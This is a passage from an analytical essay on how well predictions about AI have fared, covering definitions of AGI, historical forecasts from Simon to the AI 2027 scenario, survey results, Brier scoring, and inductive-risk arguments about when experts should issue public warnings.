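This defeats the proof, but Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown human behaviour to be learnable in a reasonable time either. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", so vagueness is a problem for this pessimistic forecast as well as for optimistic ones. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that "possible in principle" does not imply "inevitable". But they were wrong to call human-like AI in the next few decades "astronomically unlikely" on the basis of the theorem, because that certainty is also unsupported.

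Other sceptical arguments about language models may also depend less on philosophy than they seem to. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by what they claim about human-level language: that no computer could produce it, that producing it would take too long, that a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, that the networks cannot represent it, or that it is not a computational process at all. He finds that surprisingly many depend on how much data is needed. Researchers can investigate that without agreeing on what thought is.

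He also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then our existence is either an extraordinary fluke or a sign that computer scientists are badly mistaken about which problems are hard. This is a good reply to claims that human-level AI is infeasible. It is little help in predicting when such AI will arrive, because evolution took billions of years and did not work by training on records of human behaviour.

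### The dispute over defining AGI

Even a forecaster with good evidence can make a claim that nobody can check. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Brockman conceded that the term was a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Mondaq's *Special Edition*.

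R&D World reports that earlier in 2026 Huang had used a modest definition of AGI, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale on which a "competent" AGI must outdo at least half of skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A 2025 update of the DeepMind paper put AI only at the lower, "emerging" level. Depending on the definition, "AGI by 2027" could be a prediction, a description of the present or a claim about one briefly popular app.

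Two groups of researchers had already proposed opposite remedies in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a single, fixed definition. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scored models out of 100% by adding up points for ten abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Their forecast that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year had a clear meaning because they had defined the score.

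The score still depends on choices that other people might make differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for fixing the ten areas in advance, so that nobody can drop the hard ones after seeing the results, but finds that the definition doesn't settle whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. The method of averaging matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, and warn that a system could reach 90% while unable to store any new memories. Multiplying the scores instead, as a geometric mean does, would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to zero because it scored zero for memory storage.

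Blili-Hamelin and colleagues thought the field should stop treating AGI as its main goal. In their view, the term creates an illusion of consensus. For example, OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. They rejected the reply that a better definition would solve the problem, because they thought "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that people will read utopias or disasters into them however carefully researchers define them.

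For public predictions, the two remedies are more similar than they seem, because both require the speaker to be specific. A definition with ten parts works well among specialists, who will read it. A headline is less likely to include it, for the same reason that people tend to drop the label "conjecture" when they repeat Turing's prediction. A speaker addressing the public would usually do better to leave out "AGI" and name the tasks she expects AI to do.

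Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI have weakened the term's older meaning, which emphasised flexible competence in new situations. They also say that "statistical approximation" is not intelligence. Harder and less familiar tests can show whether a system is flexible. The claim about approximation concerns how a system works internally, which a prediction about capabilities does not specify.

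### What each prediction needs

The table shows which premises each of the four predictions requires.

| Prediction | Thinking is computation | Intelligence can grow without a near limit | Tests measure what they name | Past trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated score on a named benchmark by a stated date | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI will do most office work | No | No | Yes, if the evidence is test scores | Yes |
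| Superintelligence | No, if only performance counts | Yes, for nearly all important abilities | Yes | Yes, well past the human level |
| A machine that understands or is conscious | Yes, or some other theory of mind | No | Yes, and nobody has an accepted test | Of little help |

The objection from premises barely applies to the benchmark prediction. Someone who thinks machines will never think can accept the prediction, as long as the forecaster specifies the test, the software and the date. The forecaster may be overconfident about the trend, but that is a statistical error. She relies on a philosophical premise only if she adds that the score will show understanding.

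A forecast about office work doesn't require a theory of the mind either, because an employer can check whether accounts are correct without knowing whether the accountant is conscious. It does require evidence that success on tests carries over to jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) gives a reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra could work unaided for 12 hours if it had to succeed only half the time, but for just 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Many employers would want better than 80%. Huxiu also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little about AI managers in general, and many human managers have lost money on shops too. But trials like this are the right kind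 of evidence, since they measure the work itself. The objection is a good reason to ask for such trials and for a definition of "most office work", but not to dismiss the forecast.

Superintelligence is a harder case, because for most abilities nobody has a record of progress beyond the human level. Mitchell adds that human intelligence seems closely tied to emotions, a sense of self and common sense about the world. She doubts that anyone could isolate a "pure" intelligence and increase it without the rest. Her evidence is about human minds, and a machine might work differently. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov without emotions. Her argument is a good reason to distrust a confident date for superintelligence, but a weak reason to believe that it will never come. Someone who says "never" has to assume that some essential ability has a limit machines cannot pass. People who predict a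 date and people who predict "never" can both still give odds, provided they state the premise they rely on.

The objection applies fully to predictions of machine consciousness. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a computer based on the perceptron, an early neural network, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence", as Mitchell recounts. Observers could check every item on this list except the last. There is no direct test for inner experience, as Mondaq notes, and no trend in capabilities can replace one. Even a proof of the physical symbol system hypothesis would not help, because Newell and Simon defined intelligent action by its effects. A confident prediction either way therefore depends almost entirely on a disputed theory of consciousness.

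"Understanding" can refer to a capability or to inner life, depending on the speaker. Someone who predicts that AI will understand contracts by 2030 may mean that it will find the clause a client would regret signing, which a lawyer can check. If they mean that it will grasp the clause as the lawyer does, they should first say what would count as evidence.

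## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Forecasters who avoid every disputed premise about the mind can still forecast badly. People have made dated predictions about AI since 1950, and enough of those dates have passed to judge how accurate the predictions were. Critics of confident prediction usually cite the 1950s and 1960s, when experts promised too much too soon. But AI advanced faster than many forecasters expected in 2024 and 2025.

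### The four predictions of 1957

Simon and Newell's ten years ran out in November 1967, and none of their four predictions had come true.

| Prediction | By November 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | No. The best program played like a club amateur | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | No | Arguably in 1996, clearly by 2026 |
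| A computer writes music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No | Perhaps in the 1990s, but nobody fixed a test |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | No | Still no |

When AI first proved an important new theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s. The result was new, but it mattered mainly to specialists. The results of 2026 were clearly important. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars each. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd,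 2026).

The music prediction is harder to grade. In the 1990s David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners mistook for his, but the prediction was about critics, not listeners in general. Psychologists did borrow the language of computing. Ulric Neisser's influential textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, published in 1967, the year of the deadline, compared studying the mind to working out how someone has programmed a computer. But most psychological theories are still neither programs nor statements about programs.

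Simon was largely right about what machines would eventually be able to do but wrong about when. He predicted that both a chess victory and a theorem would come within ten years. The chess victory took forty years, and the theorem took between thirty-nine and sixty-nine. Even allowing for the lateness, this is a poor result, because it means he could not tell which task was harder. The eventual successes would have been little help to an executive who had planned around his deadlines.

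### Scoring stated odds

Because Simon gave no odds, nobody can say exactly how overconfident he was. When forecasters do state odds, a common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

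Suppose an expert makes ten claims, gives each a 90% chance, and sees six come true. Her Brier score is the average squared error of her forecasts, so lower is better. Each of the six true claims adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four false ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and a score of 0.33. If she had said 60% each time, the true claims would have added 0.16 each and the false ones 0.36 each, for a score of 0.24. Although most of her claims came true, she was so overconfident that she scored worse than if she had said 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

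The score is useful here because it treats enthusiasts and doubters alike. A forecaster who gives something a 5% chance is also giving a 95% chance that it won't happen, and scores 0.90 if it does. If Simon meant something like 90% for each of his four predictions, he scored 0.81, while a doubter who gave each of them 10% would have scored 0.01.

A handful of results can mislead, though, because most forecasts about AI depend on how fast the whole field moves, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Simon's four failures are therefore closer to one mistake than to four. Similarly, someone who got ten forecasts right in 2026 by assuming rapid progress may have made only one correct guess, about the pace of progress.

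### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Most older forecasts didn't include probabilities, so researchers have had to study them in other ways. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions published since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, had compiled the database. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

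Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If a prediction summarised several experts' views, he used the median expert's date. He also separated the 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise from the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs.

Expert predictions of when human-level AI would arrive commonly differed by fifty years. They were also similar to non-expert predictions: 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered in much the same way. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A twenty-year forecast is close enough to make a researcher's work sound relevant,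 but far enough away that nobody will check it during that stage of the researcher's career.

The predictions also did not fit another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

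Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts to do badly, because psychologists find that people develop good judgement in tasks that repeat and give quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right about rain, whereas someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may see two results in a career. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is large but familiar work, from "insight", which is having a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to estimate when an insight will come. Many forecasters reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. This assumes that AI requires only grind, yet few of them argued that no new insights were needed.

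The study's main weaknesses are that one person judged what each predictor meant and that the sample was narrow. Muehlhauser (2016) examined a later version of the collection and found that 46 of its 65 individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Experts and amateurs who read the same mailing lists may well give similar dates.

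The newer predictions' resemblance to the failed ones is also only limited evidence that they are wrong. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 1960 was wrong, but the same prediction made in 2008 pointed to 2028, which no longer looks unreasonable. Disagreement among experts is stronger evidence that their predictions are unreliable. When their dates are fifty years apart, most of them must be far off, however AI develops.

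### How general the early optimism was

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know whether past hype about AI was a reason to discount new forecasts. Muehlhauser, writing for the funder, went back to the original sources and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973.

Some early predictions about AI were as bad as their reputation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he thought such a machine was more likely than not to arrive before the end of the century, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

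Other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, but he vehemently denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey, which could barely travel down a straight corridor, could travel about the moon for months at a time.

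Muehlhauser also defends Simon's claim, which he traces to 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground. Muehlhauser thinks Simon may therefore not have meant human-level AI. That reading seems too generous, because people can keep a job that machines are also capable of doing if the machines are worth more elsewhere. The context therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment but not his claim about capability. Machines still lacked that capability in 1980, and in 1985, twenty years after Simon repeated the claim.

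The best evidence that the optimism was not general is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that, meaning after 2022. By most definitions, this last and largest group was right. The public had heard from Simon and Minsky rather than the doubters. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI publications give no timetable, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write one. Bellman complained of this pattern in 1958.

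The failures made the field more careful for a time. The collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from the years 1971 to 1992. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. In 1984, near the height of this excitement, senior researchers held a panel on the danger of an "AI winter" and urged colleagues not to promise too much.

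### What surveys of researchers measure

Surveys collect predictions from people who would never volunteer one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% chance at 2060.

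When asked about jobs, the researchers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years later than their date for every task. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They had asked about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all jobs, and this may have made full automation seem harder.

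The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the participants named the year by which they would give all-task AI a 50% chance, and their answers put that year 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. A headline that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore reports their answer to only one wording. Since changing the format doubled the estimate, many of the researchers probably had no settled forecast before they were asked.

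The next survey in the series took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives its main results. The 1,580 researchers gave earlier dates than before, 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all jobs, so the strange gap between the two remained. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because they now publish less in the venues where the survey found the people it invited.

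One forecast in that survey already looks far too late. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to one in the month the survey came out. A median of 2054 allows a 50% chance of an earlier solution, but hardly any of that chance can have been in the next two years.

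Another group of experts was divided on almost the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. If OpenAI's solution settles that question, an answer of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30% gets 0.49. Before the event, an outsider had no obvious way to tell which of the two groups to believe.

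### Forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for the next year or two are easier to grade, and there are now many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent batch of the problems.

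In the spring of 2026, AI also came close to a year-end forecast months early, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey asked a panel about time horizons, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of the longest software tasks an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected the record at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

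People who follow AI closely made better predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with the results. Most of these people had found the survey through a newsletter and social media account about AI.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
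| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults to fix | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI test scores well, but they missed revenue by a factor of almost two and public concern by a factor of three. Epoch AI suggests that they had better data on tests than on the rest of the world. Half of the forecasters expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Their success with test scores does not support that date, because those who expected such machines later forecast the scores about as well.

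By the autumn of 2026, even optimistic forecasts of AI test scores looked too low. In August 2025 Todd, who had argued that March that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported.

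Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI began improving faster in 2024, but he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

In Todd's comparison, the superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, the AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and only the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He suggests reading a chief executive's "six months" as six to eighteen months. OpenAI seems to have done better than that rule suggests. In 2025 it set itself the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded. In November it reported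 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The prediction counts as correct, but with reservations, because the agents still failed at over half of such tasks and OpenAI chose both the goal and the test.

Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and none has appeared. People who infer a profession's future directly from a machine's skill, as Geoffrey Hinton did for radiologists in 2016, have been less accurate.

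A forecast can underestimate the pace of AI progress and still be overconfident. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of them would miss whatever the result was, so he could identify the overconfidence before 2027. Well-calibrated people's ranges would contain the answer nine times in ten, and anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected mass unemployment and among those who thought AI was a fad.

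The State of AI Report, an annual review that publicly grades its own predictions, has one of the longest records. Of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if its writers had considered the predictions long shots, but very poor if they had been nearly certain of them.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

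In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story contains enough numbers to check against real events, and the group has checked them.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. The group had expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and it reached 74.5%. The group had also predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It judged most of its descriptions accurate, including one of agents that impressed people in demonstrations and then bungled ordinary tasks. In August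 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also admitted some misses. The Chinese government had not, as far as anyone could tell, merged the country's AI projects into one, and a survey showed no rise in public concern about AI.

These grades depend on the grader's choice of method. In February the writers got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. They preferred the first method because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative. That reason is sensible, and the method made them look worse, but a different grader could have reported a much higher number from the same facts.

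During 2025, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues pushed back their AI timelines. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasters announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

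The revisions shouldn't count against the forecasters, since a forecaster who never revises is ignoring the evidence. It is more worrying that in August even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now think is happening. METR's estimate is uncertain, and its evidence is consistent with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so the forecast may have missed by less than it now appears. But if the estimate holds, their model's forecasts were far too confident three months before it produced the new dates, and they say they haven't reached strong conclusions about what went wrong.

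Other predictions for 2027 are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major claims from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade away, as clearly wrong. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes judging that prediction by whether AI can almost completely automate AI research by the start of July 2027.

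### Denials that failed

We can grade predictions that AI will not do something in the same way as predictions that it will. We establish what the person said would not happen, by when, and how sure they were, and then compare that with what happened. Some famous arguments about AI can't be graded this way because they make no claim about capabilities. One is Searle's Chinese Room argument, which, as Armstrong and Sotala point out, would not be refuted by a machine that behaved exactly like a human.

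In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation needs intuition. He was wrong, as computers now translate very well. Muehlhauser found that Taube offered little argument for his claim beyond a misuse of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematics. Taube also seems to have argued that machines could not learn, although he admitted that some programs had already learned to play checkers.

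Hubert Dreyfus's record is harder to judge, because he was right about chess in 1967 and wrong about everyday language. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he came to think it was largely correct about the methods of the time. He thinks Dreyfus wrote loosely and often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with those methods. This interpretation is reasonable, but it replaces what Dreyfus said with something more accurate, just as "machines did it eventually" does for Simon.

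A recent denial failed much faster. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's coming success in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. The success came about fourteen months later. Marcus gave no number, so his error can't be measured exactly, but if "pure fantasy" means a 2% chance, his Brier score is 0.96. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. Todd expected AGI soon and Marcus thought that expectation absurd, yet they made nearly the same mistake.

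Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, showed in a 1963 survey of AI that a forecaster could be sceptical and careful even when the field was new. He expected heuristic programming to advance remarkably over the next ten or twenty years. He thought simulated networks of nerve cells had a "long-range future" but expected nothing spectacular from them in that time, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. The forecast about networks held up well, since they did not come to dominate AI until after 2012. Shannon said what might prove him wrong and did not claim that networks would never succeed. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative because technology often grows exponentially, and Todd admitted to much the same mistake in 2026.

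### What a mixed record permits

Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions, so no fixed correction will work, and the record supports wider ranges of dates more than it supports earlier or later ones. The simplest lesson people draw from the 1960s, to discount whatever AI experts promise, would have made the forecasts of 2025 worse, since most already underestimated progress. The opposite rule, that AI always beats expectations, rests on about two years of evidence and would have been badly wrong in 1965.

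The record of past predictions about AI supports making some fairly confident ones. People who followed AI closely were good at predicting AI systems' test scores a year ahead, and when they were wrong, the result was usually within twenty points of their prediction. They were much less reliable about money and public opinion. Experts give different predictions about human-level AI when the question is worded differently.

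Forecasters also disagree with one another. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a majority of them would accept that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Six months later Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The definitions differ a little, and new evidence had arrived in between, but nothing in the record justifies either group in stating its date as fact, or anyone else in telling the public that such AI is certainly decades away.

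Some of this is because the field is young, which affects people who make forecasts about language models today as it did Simon. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes the 2026 report from the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. The panel acknowledged that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be, and said that the next five years would be just as surprising if the pace continued.

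The field's youth never fully excused its bad predictions, as Shannon's caution in 1963 shows, and it explains less every year. The lack of feedback explains more. People who forecast next year's test scores can learn from their mistakes within months and improve, as Todd did, but people who forecast AGI in 2050 will learn little from the result until then, however old the field is.

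## What false alarms and missed warnings cost

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, so anyone deciding whether to make a public prediction has to consider which mistake would do more harm. A false alarm is a warning of something that does not happen. A missed warning is a failure to announce a harm that experts had reason to expect and that then happens. People who call confident predictions irresponsible tend to worry about false alarms and broken promises, while people who believe in a duty to warn worry about silence. They disagree partly about how much harm each mistake does and who suffers it.

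### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk, the idea Intemann used to decide when exaggeration becomes hype, comes from an older argument about whether scientists can keep moral values out of their work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never proves completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison. A factory inspector can pass a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence, because a faulty buckle does little harm.

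Rudner wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

The philosopher Carl Hempel named inductive risk in 1965, and *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) showed how it works inside a study, using research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists give rats different doses and compare their cancer rates with those of undosed rats. If they demand a large difference before blaming the chemical, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and if they accept a small difference, the reverse happens. False alarms lead to rules that cost industry too much, while missed effects lead to rules that leave the public exposed. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats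 already cost about $3 million.

Douglas agreed with Hempel that values cannot make a hypothesis more or less likely to be true. They affect only how much evidence someone should want before accepting it. A researcher who dreads a disaster may therefore speak about it on weaker evidence than usual, but her dread is not evidence that it will happen.

By this reasoning, a prediction that AI will soon replace a profession needs far more evidence than a prediction that it will write better limericks, because young people may rely on the first when choosing a career.

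### Leaving the decision to others

A forecaster might try to avoid these judgements by giving a probability and letting listeners decide what to do about it. Jeffrey (1956) defended this approach in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The doctor should require more certainty than the vet, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will fail one of them. If the scientist gives both the same probability, each can make the right decision.

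Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and so must still have decided that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept such hypotheses either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal.

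Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that included slides of rat livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The tumour counts differed across the three evaluations, and the seven pathologists had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and an official who sees only the final figures cannot correct for that choice.

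AI forecasters make similar choices. They decide which trend to extend and whether a system must succeed 50% or 80% of the time. The wording of a survey question can also shift experts' predicted dates by many years. A listener who hears only "30% by 2035" doesn't know about these choices or the effect of the wording.

Philosophers still disagree about Jeffrey's reply, and Hatchwell offers a new defence of it in *Individual values and inductive risk*. Stating a probability, as Jeffrey advises, is a good way to make a public prediction, because a medical student, an investor and a legislator can all use the same probability in different ways. But his advice doesn't tell an expert whether to speak at all. According to the overview *Inductive Risk*, Isaac Levi, another of Rudner's critics, distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. Calling a press conference is an action,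 and the expert is responsible for its foreseeable effects even if the probability she gives is correct.

### The threshold for a warning

Jeffrey's article also contains a method for making such a decision: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the higher total. For a warning, let p be the probability of the danger, B the benefit of giving the warning if the danger is real, and C the cost of giving it if the danger is not. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of warning is

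p × B − (1 − p) × C.

This is above zero when p × (B + C) is greater than C, so the expert should warn when

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a true warning would do 100 units of good and a false one 5 units of harm. A warning would then do more good than harm on average if its probability of being true were above 5/105, or about 4.8%. An expert who always warned at this probability would raise about twenty false alarms for every true one. She would break even, because the twenty false alarms would do 100 units of harm and the true warning 100 units of good. A long list of false alarms therefore does not prove that she was wrong to speak.

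The benefit B is the harm the warning would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the disaster would do. If people can do almost nothing about a danger, B is small however terrible the danger is. Reducing B from 100 to 10 raises the threshold to 33%. An estimate of 10%, like the ones some AI researchers gave in September 2026, may therefore be well above or well below the threshold, depending on how much listeners can do about the danger.

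So far the calculation treats each warning as if it were the last. If a false alarm makes people less likely to heed later warnings, it has a further cost, L, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + L) / (B + C + L).

Suppose one more danger lies ahead, heeding a warning about it would again do 100 units of good, and each false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to heed that warning. Then L is 10. If five such dangers lie ahead, L is 50.

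| Loss to later warnings from one false alarm (L) | Threshold, with B = 100 and C = 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 13.0% |
| 50 | 35.5% |

People who agree about the danger and the immediate harm from a false alarm can thus disagree about whether to warn, because they disagree about how quickly the public stops listening. Silence can also reduce trust, since people who learn after a disaster that experts saw it coming and kept quiet may ignore those experts next time. Avoiding that loss of trust is part of B, so it lowers the threshold.

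### Whether people stop listening

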